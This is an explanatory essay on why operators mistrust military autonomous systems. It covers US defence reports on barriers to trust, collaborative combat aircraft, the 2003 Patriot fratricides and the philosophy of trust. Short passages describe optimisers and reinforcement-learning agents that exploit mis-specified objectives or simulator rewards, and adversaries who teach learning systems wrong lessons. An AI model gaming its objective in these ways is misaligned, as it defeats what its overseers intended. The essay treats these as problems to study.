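# Why operators mistrust military autonomous systems: non-human problem-solving, opacity, weak self-awareness and unnatural interfaces

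## Military autonomous systems and the barriers to trusting them

A military autonomous system is a machine or software that chooses among courses of action to reach a goal a person has set. Proposed uses include clearing sea mines, defending computer networks, planning air operations and flying combat missions beside crewed fighters. During a mission, an operator directs or supervises the system and has to judge how far to rely on it. An operator who misjudges this may leave a capable system unused or keep relying on one that is failing.

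Two US defence reports trace part of this problem to how the machines work and communicate. In its *Summer Study on Autonomy*, the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, listed six barriers to trust. *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019) presented a revised list, also of six barriers. Its lead author, Greg Zacharias, was the US Air Force's chief scientist from 2015 to 2018.

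### Automation, autonomy and supervision

The Defense Science Board defined an automated system as one that follows prescriptive rules without deviation, whereas an autonomous system must develop and choose among possible courses of action based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. By these definitions, a modern airliner's autoland function is automated because it carries out one well-defined task. Zacharias and colleagues complain that people often call such systems autonomous once they become complex enough.

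Autonomy in this sense means that somebody delegates a decision to the machine and sets the boundaries within which it may act. The board conceded that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. In 2012, an earlier task force of the board had advised the Pentagon to stop defining levels of autonomy and instead specify which cognitive work the human does and which the computer does, since the division may change from one phase of a mission to the next. Zacharias and colleagues offer no formal definition. They describe a supervisor who would like to tell an autonomous system what to do, what not to do and perhaps why, but not how to do it or how to handle unplanned events. Leaving out the "how" makes such a system useful, but it also makes trust difficult, because an operator who has not prescribed the method cannot check the machine's conduct against a procedure.

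The board used "autonomy at rest" for software that plans or gives expert advice, and "autonomy in motion" for robots and vehicles that act in the physical world. Amazon, its commercial example, had both kinds, with a recommendation engine that assessed customers' tastes and robots that moved goods around warehouses. A person can usually review a plan before anyone carries it out, but may have far less time to review the actions of a vehicle in motion.

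How closely a person oversees the machine is a separate matter. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human "on the loop", the machine goes ahead while a person supervises and can intervene. The board tied these terms to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in the version of November 2012:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets that a human operator has selected and authorised.
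- A human-supervised autonomous weapon can engage targets while a person keeps the power to stop the engagement, with an exception, in the board's summary, for time-critical attacks on platforms or installations.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

The directive did not forbid the development of lethal autonomous weapons, though it demanded a much more rigorous review before approval.

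A machine that needs an operator's approval will not proceed if the operator does nothing, but one that needs only supervision will. A supervisor therefore relies on the machine by default, and has to notice trouble in time and know what to do about it. The board regarded it as well documented that people struggle when they must suddenly take over a complex problem that automation has been handling.

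### Collaborative combat aircraft

In 2016 the US military had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 per cent of its total, but people remotely operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems. The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters under a person's direction, are a step away from remote control. The service cleared the first of them for production in June 2026 (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Anduril builds the FQ-44 (YFQ-44A in its test version) and General Atomics builds the FQ-42.

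Flight tests have since moved closer to how the Air Force intends to use the aircraft. In July, Military Times reported the first firing of an inert AIM-120 missile from a YFQ-44A. In October, an F-22 pilot commanded a single YFQ-44A in flight. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) identified the F-22 as the first crewed jet due to direct CCAs from the air. According to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, the pilot sent broad tactical orders instead of flying the drone, and its onboard software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Zacharias and colleagues described nearly the same relationship, in which the human supplies the "what" and the machine works out the "how".

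Shield AI says its Hivemind software controlled several CCAs on 26 October as they flew in formation and practised tactics against air targets beyond visual range. The company did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. Shield AI also says Hivemind carried out the F-22 pilot's orders earlier that month, according to Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*.

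In late 2026, the programme is therefore in production but still in development. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 overall. It has requested $2.37 billion for the programme for fiscal year 2027, including $1.37 billion for research and development. At the end of September, it had not chosen a supplier for the mission autonomy software, the part that matters most to an operator's trust. The general in charge of the portfolio said the choice was close (Shephard Media, *US Air Force CCA programme to achieve multiple milestones*).

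The Air Force and General Atomics both call these aircraft "semi-autonomous", and Airforce Technology's *GA-ASI selects Spirit Defense for FQ-42 combat aircraft fuselage work* repeats the label. In Directive 3000.09, the term had a precise meaning based on who selects the target. In a company's description of an aircraft, it may mean only that a human is somewhere in command, so readers cannot tell from the label alone who authorises a shot.

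Trust has been a concern since the programme's early days. Losey (2022) covered it in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*, four years before the production contracts. Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, told a think-tank audience in July 2026 that "you have to accumulate a basis for trust over time". Not all operators mistrust the aircraft, however. Kendall recalled asking a crew who were developing CCA tactics why they did not resist the aircraft more, and a young fighter pilot answered that the drones were going to save their lives. This is one anecdote about people whose job was to make the aircraft work, but it illustrates that pilots also have strong reasons to want such a machine.

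### Why war is harder than a warehouse

Trust is roughly a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Zacharias and colleagues express this vulnerability as expected loss, which depends on how often a system fails and how much harm each failure does. The expected loss is small for an autonomous forklift in a warehouse. It does a repetitive, well-understood task, so it seldom fails, and when it does, a pallet may fall off. Many military tasks are uncertain and complex, which makes failure more likely, and a failure may kill someone. Even if two machines each failed once in ten thousand tasks, people would treat one that struck friendly troops differently from one that dropped pallets.

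An adversary adds to the risk, because the failure rate then depends on the adversary's actions as well as on the machine and its surroundings. Opponents can feed a system false satellite-navigation signals, jam its communications, attack its software or, if it learns from experience, stage misleading situations to teach it the wrong lesson. They will look for the conditions in which the machine fails and try to create them. A good record in peacetime trials is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will perform in combat.

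The Defense Science Board identified two further advantages for commercial users. A company can adapt the environment to the machine, by mapping it in advance or removing whatever confuses the sensors, whereas a military unit often has to operate in a place as it finds it. A company can also give the easy parts of a job to the machine and keep people on the hard parts until the technology improves. In contested territory, a military unit may have no one available to do the hard parts because communications are cut or the danger is too great.

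Military and commercial systems differ less sharply than the warehouse example suggests. The board itself named cyberspace as an area where commercial systems face intelligent opponents, and it saw self-driving cars and medical advisory systems moving out of controlled settings. It also judged that the overwhelming majority of potential military applications were non-lethal. A program that schedules spare parts for an air base has more in common with Amazon's software than with a CCA. High stakes and intelligent opponents make trust hard to earn, and a system does not necessarily face either just because the military uses it.

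### Two lists of barriers

The reports' lists correspond closely, with some telling changes of wording.

| Defense Science Board | Zacharias and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Lack of human-analog sensing and thinking | Lack of analogical "thinking" |
| Lack of self-awareness or environmental awareness | Lack of self-awareness or environmental awareness |
| Low observability, predictability, directability and auditability | Low transparency and traceability |
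| Low mutual understanding of common goals | Low mutual understanding of common goals |
| Ineffective interfaces | Non-natural communications interfaces |
| Systems that learn | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Lack of applicable training and exercises |

The most important change is in the first row. The board used "human-analog sensing and thinking" to cover two points. A machine may have sensors and data that its human teammates lack, and so may start from different assumptions about its surroundings. It may also process information differently, since a deep neural network or an optimisation algorithm can reach its answer in a way that no human decision-maker would. Zacharias and colleagues kept only the second point, under the name "analogical thinking", and defined its absence as solving a problem in a way that is not at all like a human's. "Analogical" more commonly refers to reasoning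 by analogy from a known case to a new one, which is a different ability. Zacharias and colleagues also said that the harm comes from the operator's worry that the unfamiliar approach is faulty or that nobody has validated it.

An autonomous system's behavior can look strange to its operator because the two have different sensor data. Suppose a CCA turns away from its assigned route because its sensors have picked up a threat that the pilot's have not. The turn would look strange to the pilot even if the software reasoned exactly as a pilot would. The remedy would be to share the data, since making the machine think more like a person would not help.

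The board's third barrier combined four properties that an operator might want. Observability means that teammates can see the machine's relevant state, and predictability means that they can anticipate what it will do next. Directability means that they can intervene to correct or stop it. Auditability means that the machine keeps an unalterable and comprehensible record of the reasoning behind its actions. The 2019 replacements, transparency and traceability, cover observability and auditability fairly well. *Autonomous Horizons* lists predictability elsewhere, among the attributes that raise trust, but directability is not among the 2019 barriers. This is a loss, because an operator might reasonably accept a machine that is hard to understand if they can easily stop it.

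The board worried that a system that adapts with use will outgrow the tests it passed before entering service. Zacharias and colleagues instead count learning from experience among the properties a proficient autonomous system needs. Both positions are defensible, but they conflict, because the more a machine improves in the field, the less its original certification applies. The 2019 list of barriers replaces learning systems with a shortage of joint training, which leaves operators unsure where they can and cannot trust the machine. The board had recommended that humans and machines train together, but had not listed the lack of such training as a separate barrier.

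The remaining changes are smaller. On self-awareness, both lists cover a system's knowledge of its own health and surroundings, such as a low battery or jammed communications. Zacharias and colleagues add that a system without this knowledge may overstate its confidence in a solution made outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions it was designed for. On goals, the board recalled airliner accidents of the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around (abandoning the landing). On interfaces, the board was mainly concerned that pointing and clicking is slow. The later report adds that operators lose the tone of voice, facial expression and body language that practised human teams use to convey nuance.

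The lists also differ in their stated subject. The board introduced its barriers as characteristics that may undercut a system's competence, reliability and integrity, which bear on whether the machine deserves trust. Zacharias and colleagues present theirs as barriers to people actually trusting it. Several items belong under both headings. If a drone cannot detect that it has left its operating envelope, it is reasonable for a pilot to hesitate to rely on it, and a better display or a friendlier voice would only hide the defect.

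Both lists are expert judgement. The board drew on briefings about a sample of Pentagon programmes, commercial work and international activity. Zacharias and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and credit the board with several of the barriers they list, so the overlap between the lists is not independent confirmation. Neither list ranks the barriers by importance or comes from an experiment in which researchers removed one barrier at a time and measured the change in operators' trust. The lists are best read as hypotheses from people with long experience of the problem.

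### The four tenets of trust

Zacharias and colleagues propose four "tenets of trust" to overcome these barriers, which they want engineers to address from the start of design. Cognitive congruence and transparency means that the system should, if possible, approach a problem as a proficient human would, and should in any case let people follow the rationale for its decisions. Situation awareness means that it should monitor its own health and surroundings and use that knowledge to estimate how well it will perform. Human-systems integration calls for interfaces that feel natural to people and support discussion of goals and the division of roles as well as the immediate task. Human-system teaming and training would have operators and machines practise together across many missions and threats, including cases in which the machine's behaviour is compromised, so that each builds a working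 model of the other.

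## What it means to trust a machine, and when trust is justified

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A widely cited 1995 definition by Mayer and colleagues, quoted by Zacharias and colleagues, makes the idea of trust as vulnerability more exact. A person who trusts another party expects it to do something they consider important, whether or not they can monitor or control it. This definition fits the supervisor of an autonomous system well, since a supervisor can often watch the machine but cannot always stop it in time.

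Trust in this sense is a state of mind. Trustworthiness is the machine's fitness for a task in given conditions, and reliance is the act of letting its output or action stand. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, uses the example of a ship's compass, which a sailor can rely on until nearby iron nails pull the needle away from north. The nails make the compass less trustworthy at once, but the sailor may keep trusting and relying on it until the ship reaches the wrong shore.

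Trustworthiness is also specific to a kind of work. Devitt compares it to that of a soldier who has passed basic training, whom others consider trustworthy for a prescribed set of activities. Extending it to other activities requires a separate argument.

Trust and reliance often go together, but people also rely on things they distrust. Devitt gives the example of people who accept a privacy policy because they want an online service, even when they expect the company to share their data. A military operator may rely on a distrusted machine because they have been ordered to or have no time to do anything else. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance with a log of accepted recommendations, but neither shows whether trust in the machine was justified.

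Calibrated trust rises and falls with trustworthiness. Zacharias and colleagues, drawing on work by Kelly and colleagues from 2003, set out the four possible combinations of trust and reliability:

| | Low reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Overtrust: the operator accepts the machine's errors | Appropriate trust: the operator uses a good machine |
| Low trust | Appropriate distrust: the operator sets a poor machine aside | Undertrust: the operator leaves a good machine unused |

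The accidents they describe all involve overtrust. In one, a DC-10 touched down about halfway along a runway at Kennedy Airport, some 50 knots too fast. The automatic throttle had probably failed, and the crew never noticed, apparently because they were not watching the airspeed. In another, a Tesla driver who was reportedly watching a film died when the car's autopilot failed to identify a lorry blocking its path. US accident investigators listed among the causes his overreliance on the automation and a design that let him stop watching the road for long periods. Undertrust is harder to document, because nobody investigates a mission that went slightly worse than it would have with a machine's help.

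The four combinations are useful terms, but they reduce reliability to a single figure. Most machines are more reliable in some conditions than in others, so the same degree of trust in a machine may be too low on one mission and too high on the next.

### Knowing when to rely on the machine

Suppose an operator classifies radar contacts with a machine's help. The operator is right 80 per cent of the time in all conditions. The machine is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar conditions and 60 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and each kind of condition makes up half the cases. These invented figures show how the operator's policy for relying on the machine affects accuracy.

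| When the operator relies on the machine | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always | ½ × 90 + ½ × 60 | 75% |
| Never | ½ × 80 + ½ × 80 | 80% |
| Only in familiar conditions | ½ × 90 + ½ × 80 | 85% |
| Only in unfamiliar conditions | ½ × 80 + ½ × 60 | 70% |

Under both of the last two policies, the operator defers to the machine in half of all cases, yet the results differ by 15 percentage points. The gain comes from knowing when to trust the machine. An operator here who simply trusted it more, going from never relying on it to always relying on it, would lose five points.

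In practice, operators will sometimes misjudge the conditions. Let *p* be the probability that the operator recognises them correctly, and suppose the operator relies on the machine whenever they seem familiar. Accuracy is then 80 + 10*p* per cent in familiar conditions and 80 − 20(1 − *p*) per cent in unfamiliar ones, which averages 70 + 15*p* per cent. An operator who can only guess (*p* = ½) gets 77.5 per cent, which is worse than working alone. The machine helps only if the operator recognises the conditions more than two-thirds of the time. The threshold is above one-half because relying on the machine in unfamiliar conditions lowers accuracy by 20 points, while relying on it in familiar ones raises accuracy by only 10.

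Whether blanket trust is justified also depends on how often the machine faces familiar conditions. If nine cases in ten were familiar, an operator who always relied on the machine would be right 87 per cent of the time and would have little reason to be selective. If only two in ten were familiar, the same operator would be right 66 per cent of the time. Peacetime trials may consist mostly of familiar cases and combat mostly of unfamiliar ones, so blanket trust can look justified for years and then fail even though the machine has not changed.

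The example does not consider an operator who can judge individual answers, perhaps helped by a sound confidence score from the machine, and who might therefore do better than 85 per cent. It also counts all errors equally, whereas the crew of an air defence battery may die if they ignore a real missile and may kill their own side if they fire on a false alarm.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

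Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Because it applies programmed criteria, it is closer to automation than to autonomy as the previous section defined them. But in automatic mode, its crews have the same task as the supervisor of an autonomous system.

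According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system designed to defend against the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Patriot operates in lower, more cluttered airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to take part in every step of an interception. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but in Hawley's account the Army was complacent after the war.

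Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. A symbol on the crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft answers a radio signal with a code, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. They destroyed a British Tornado that had just begun descending towards its base, killing both people aboard.

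The board listed eight contributory factors, of which three concerned the classification software, the engagement rules and the crew's preparation:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Its programmers had based them on the many types found worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado met them.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
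- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training dealt with generic threats and gave little attention to spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The remaining factors would have made the decision difficult for any crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. (The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own.) The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft were using. The Tornado's encrypted IFF would have prevented the engagement if it had replied, but it had a fault, probably a power failure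 that gave no warning in the cockpit. Finally, aircraft routes took no account of the Patriot batteries, and the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

US Central Command, which ran the war, investigated separately. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The two investigations' findings are compatible, but an inquiry that considered only the IFF failure would have missed the role of the classification criteria and the training.

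After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, this precaution failed to save Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was returning to its carrier from central Iraq.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary of the case. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also detected a missile and concluded that it was the target. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. Such agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, because systems of the same design may misread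 the same contact in the same way.

Hawley describes the final step differently. The system had reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the command centre then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

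The accounts conflict on whether anyone ordered a launch. Central Command's account is official, but only a summary was published. Hawley wrote 14 years after the event, but he had worked on the Army laboratory's review of both shootdowns, and the staff for that review read inquiry documents. His version also explains how the new precaution could fail. Commanders had added a human decision, but the person making it was not thinking about which mode the machine was in.

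A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) also found that Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight clear successes and one probable one. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same skies, so even a tiny error rate matters. If the system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, and nearly a third of all alarms would be false.

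In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs this kind of error rate, measured per engagement. The error rate per flight, about one in 20,000, would make the same system look almost perfect.

The general who requested Hawley's review complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The review found much of the explanation higher in the chain of command. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify tracked objects, but operator training and tactics did not reflect this. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions and train them through rote drills. Its board of inquiry considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

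The inquiries documented that the crews relied on the machine, but nobody measured their trust at the time, so it is too simple to say that they trusted it too much. Their reliance followed from training, a deadline of about a minute and, in the Tornado case, poor communications. The institution had decided to trust the system long before the crews came on duty.

Patriot operators relied heavily on the system despite features that, according to the two lists of barriers to trust, should have made them wary. Its automatic mode gave them few chances to influence its decisions, and the Defense Science Board judged its displays and software a poor match for the conditions of the war. An opaque machine can produce overtrust as easily as mistrust, particularly if the people using it have heard mostly about its successes.

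The board's task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control of major system actions. According to Hawley, it also wanted operators to train on confusing scenarios that included events they had not been briefed on. Such training would help them recognise when to stop relying on the machine, which the standby precaution did not do.

### Performance and the remaining barriers

In a 2004 review, Lee and See concluded that people trust a system more when it appears competent, dependable, predictable and free of faults or compromise, and when it gives timely answers that reduce uncertainty. Zacharias and colleagues, who summarise the review, observe that all of these factors are closely related to how well the system does its job, and conclude that the more proficient a system appears, the more people will trust it.

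In Hawley's account, Patriot's seeming success against Scud missiles in 1991 encouraged its users to trust the system without question. But that success was against one kind of target, so it gave them little evidence of how the software would treat a friendly jet descending towards its base.

Errors can also reduce trust by more than they should. Devitt argues that people hold machines to a higher standard of competence than they hold other people, and that a single failure can destroy trust built over many successes. An image classifier that mistakes wavy lines for a starfish may lose a user's trust despite a good record. Devitt also notes that the first death involving Tesla's autopilot received disproportionate media attention, even though human drivers make fatal errors of perception all the time. These examples do not show how large or common the effect is.

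If trust depends mostly on how well a machine appears to perform, some of the listed barriers have little separate effect on it. Better self-awareness, for example, would improve the machine's performance as well as the operator's opinion of it, so it would be hard to tell how much of any gain in trust came from self-awareness itself.

Transparency, by contrast, can help even when the machine's accuracy stays the same. In the worked example, a display that allowed a guessing operator to recognise the conditions perfectly would raise accuracy from 77.5 to 85 per cent, but it would not help an operator who already recognised them. Engineers could also reach 85 per cent by raising the machine's accuracy in unfamiliar conditions from 60 to 80 per cent, after which the operator could rely on it every time. A programme with limited money may have to choose between improving the machine and improving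 the display.

A machine that solves problems in ways people would not is a harder case. If it has a long record in the same conditions, the operator can rely on that record and need not care much about the method. In new conditions there is no record, and a recognisable method may be one of the few clues to how the machine will perform. Non-human problem-solving should therefore be less of a barrier to trust in routine work than in combat against an inventive opponent. This expectation follows from the argument about calibration, but experiments would have to test whether operators behave this way.

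### Whether trust is the right concept for weapons

According to Devitt, philosophers have traditionally held that people rely on objects but trust other conscious agents. We rely on a shelf to hold our books, and it would be odd to feel betrayed if it collapsed. On this view, a soldier cannot trust a weapon, and talk of trust may lead people to expect loyalty or concern from something that has neither.

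Roff and Danks, in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, distinguish two kinds of trust. "Thin" trust depends on knowing what something will do, and it works only in known contexts. "Thick" trust depends on knowing why the other party acts, which allows one soldier to anticipate another in situations their training never covered. Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment, but thick trust in each other.

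An autonomous weapon that adapts and makes its own plans may do something new even in a known context, which undermines thin trust. It also lacks human beliefs, desires and reasons, so soldiers are unlikely to know why it acts, which makes thick trust difficult. Roff and Danks conclude that greater autonomy paradoxically leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

Patriot seems at first to be a counterexample, because the Army's trust grew as it used the automatic mode more. Roff and Danks could reasonably reply that Patriot applies fixed criteria and is therefore still equipment in their sense, and that they are asking when soldiers are able to trust a weapon in the ways the battlefield requires, not how much they happen to trust it. Even so, the Tornado's loss shows that thin trust is harder to justify than it sounds. The software classified the aircraft as its programmers had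 specified, but a friendly jet could meet the specification, and the Patriot crew's training had not prepared them to spot the mistake.

Roff and Danks leave open the possibility that soldiers could trust such weapons. They suggest giving each system a specialist handler like a military dog's, training the system with the whole unit, and changing how the military develops and buys such systems so that everyone involved understands them. They think all three may be necessary.

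Malle and Ullman divide trust differently, based on how ordinary people use trust-related words. Wood (2026) applies their scheme to weapons in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. Performance trust concerns whether something is reliable and capable, while moral trust concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People mostly judge machines on performance, but they judge each other on both performance and morality.

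A weapon that deserves more performance trust than another may deserve less moral trust. Wood imagines two targeting systems. One reliably finds and destroys enemy vehicles but ignores nearby civilians. The other strikes less reliably because its designers made it hold back when civilians are at risk. The first deserves more performance trust and the second more moral trust, and a single rating of trustworthiness would hide the difference. Trust also depends on the mission. Peacekeepers might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while a regular unit fighting a comparable army might trust the same drone for its ability to kill.

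A sceptic can answer that the restraint in the second system belongs to its designers. Devitt develops a similar idea with a business management model that divides trust into competence and integrity. The machine would supply the competence, and the organisations that build it and report honestly on its limits would supply the integrity. This account seems better for present weapons because it places moral judgement on people who can answer for their decisions. In the Patriot case, that would mean examining what testers knew about misclassification and why so little of it reached the crews. It would also mean examining the software's broad criteria, which made it less likely to miss a real missile but increased the risk to friendly aircraft.

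Wood also wants responsibility to stay with people, but puts more of it on those who use the machine. He uses the comparison with animals to argue that operators of opaque systems should see themselves as handlers, who remain answerable for what the system does. He treats the analogy as an imperfect starting point. Its practical value will depend on what the handler knows and has time to do. A dog handler learns an animal's habits over months and can usually call it back, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute and had learned little in training about when their system was likely to be wrong.

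## Machines that solve problems in ways people would not

### Cognitive congruence

Cognitive congruence is the degree to which a machine and its operator represent and work through a problem in the same way. Zacharias and colleagues are referring to it when they list a lack of "analogical thinking" among the barriers to trust.

People interpret events through frames, which are remembered outlines of how familiar kinds of situations go. A traffic jam means being late for work to someone commuting, but being late for dinner to someone driving to a restaurant. Zacharias and colleagues argue that operators and machines also need a common frame to understand a situation together. They cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects misunderstandings between self-driving cars and pedestrians because the two interpret the same traffic differently.

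A pilot and a drone can frame a situation the same way using different data. A pilot who sees a smoke trail and a drone that detects a burst of heat may both identify a missile launch. They can also frame the same data differently. If an enemy radar falls silent, the pilot may suspect an ambush while the drone's software registers one fewer threat. The drone's next move will then puzzle the pilot, even if its sensors and software are working as designed.

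Congruence is still vague as a design goal. Proficient pilots differ from one another, and Zacharias and colleagues do not say how closely a machine must match any of them. They consider how to define a frame that humans and machines could share an open problem.

### Where unfamiliar solutions come from

Some unfamiliar behaviour comes from differences in sensors. A drone with an infrared camera may see as well at night as by day, so its software may choose a time and route that a pilot who relies on eyesight would not consider.

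Optimisation can also produce solutions that people would not choose. An optimising program compares many possible plans and picks the one that scores best on an objective function, a number its designers chose to represent success. It may consider plans that no human planner would think of, and it ignores whatever the number leaves out. A CCA test pilot, writing in War on the Rocks, describes a patrol in which one corner of the assigned area becomes unavailable. A person would barely change the route, but the aircraft's decision-making software might cut the corner to cover more ground. This is a better patrol if the commander wants as much ground covered as possible, but if the commander wants the boundary watched, it is a worse one because the objective function measures the wrong thing.

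Machine learning widens the gap, because training that minimises average error need not produce knowledge that matches a person's. Zacharias and colleagues give the example of image classifiers, which the right kind of noise can fool even though a person would still recognise the object. Such a classifier may agree with people about nearly every picture and still work quite differently.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward when they turn out well and adjusts its behaviour to get more. It may need millions of games to learn, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that developers can rarely supply human players on that scale. Programs therefore often train by self-play, against or alongside copies of themselves. These programs get no reward for playing like a person unless the designers add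 one.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) lists simulated dogfights among the contests in which this method has produced superhuman play, citing the 2020 AlphaDogfight trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Simulators can also reward tactics that would be reckless in the air, such as head-on gun attacks, because a collision that would kill a pilot only loses the agent a round. A pilot who saw an agent attack head-on would have to work out whether it had found a real advantage or had learned the tactic only because crashes in the simulator did no lasting harm.

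The cooperative card game Hanabi shows how private a self-taught style can become. In the two-player version, the players build five piles of cards together, one for each colour, in ascending order. They can see each other's cards but not their own. They may communicate only through a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. A perfect score is 25. To do well, players have to work out why their partner gave a particular hint or made a particular move. Siu and colleagues collected average scores that earlier studies had reported for learned agents:

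| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With machines it had not trained with | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | No figure |
| SAD with an added prediction task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

The studies used different methods, so small differences in score mean little. But an agent whose score falls from 24 to 3 with a new partner has learned conventions that only its copies use. Other-Play was designed to prevent such conventions, but it still scored much lower with people than with unfamiliar machines. For comparison, pairs of people average 17 on one online platform.

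### From an unfamiliar solution to a veto

The argument that such machines erode trust has four premises:

1. The machine reaches its answer by a route that is unfamiliar to its operator.
2. Operators predict and check a partner by imagining what they would do themselves.
3. With an unfamiliar machine this check fails, so a good surprise looks like a fault.
4. The operator therefore vetoes the action or stops using the machine.

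Learned systems often solve problems in unfamiliar ways, but this is not inevitable, since programmers can write human conventions into a machine's rules. During a mission, an operator usually sees what the machine does and not how it decided to do it, so an optimiser that picks the course a pilot would have picked causes no alarm. The operator's confidence may be misplaced, because the optimiser, like the image classifiers, may agree with people only until conditions change.

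Research on expertise lends some support to the idea that operators check a partner against their own judgement. In Gary Klein's recognition-primed model, experts recognise a situation as typical of a kind they know, so deciding takes much less mental effort. That knowledge is less useful when a partner breaks the usual patterns. But people can also learn to predict a partner by working with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) draws on joint activity theory, which holds that members of skilled teams anticipate one another through shared knowledge and habits of coordination built up over time. Similarly, a dog handler predicts a dog from experience of dogs, without asking what a person would do in its place. The second premise is therefore most plausible before an operator has learned the machine's habits.

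The CCA test pilot describes machine behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected" as a new phenomenon, and admits to a test pilot's instinct to stop whenever a machine does something surprising. That instinct could lead a pilot to treat correct behaviour as a fault. On the autonomy software's first live flight in a CCA, the agent had to hold an altitude and airspeed within a set area and work out which way to turn to stay inside it. This would have been easy for a person or an ordinary autopilot, but the aircraft made what the pilot calls an "inappropriate" turn. The pilot overrode it with a pre-planned heading to reduce the risk that another unexpected turn would cause a mid-air collision.

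The flight shows how readily a surprise leads to a veto. The veto may still have been right, because the pilot described the turn as incorrect as well as unexpected.

A better example of a good surprise comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. Ilachinski (2017) recounts in *AI, Robots, and Swarms* that one move in the second game surprised Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes. According to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), people first took this move, now famous as move 37, for a mistake and later understood that it was pivotal. A supervisor who could veto AlphaGo's moves might well have blocked this one.

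Move 37 shows that a machine's unexpected choice can be a good one, but not that such choices are common. Lee was also AlphaGo's opponent, so he never had to decide whether to rely on it. Go has fixed rules and a definite result, which allowed observers to eventually see that the move was good, but a pilot who cancels a drone's manoeuvre may never find out whether it would have worked.

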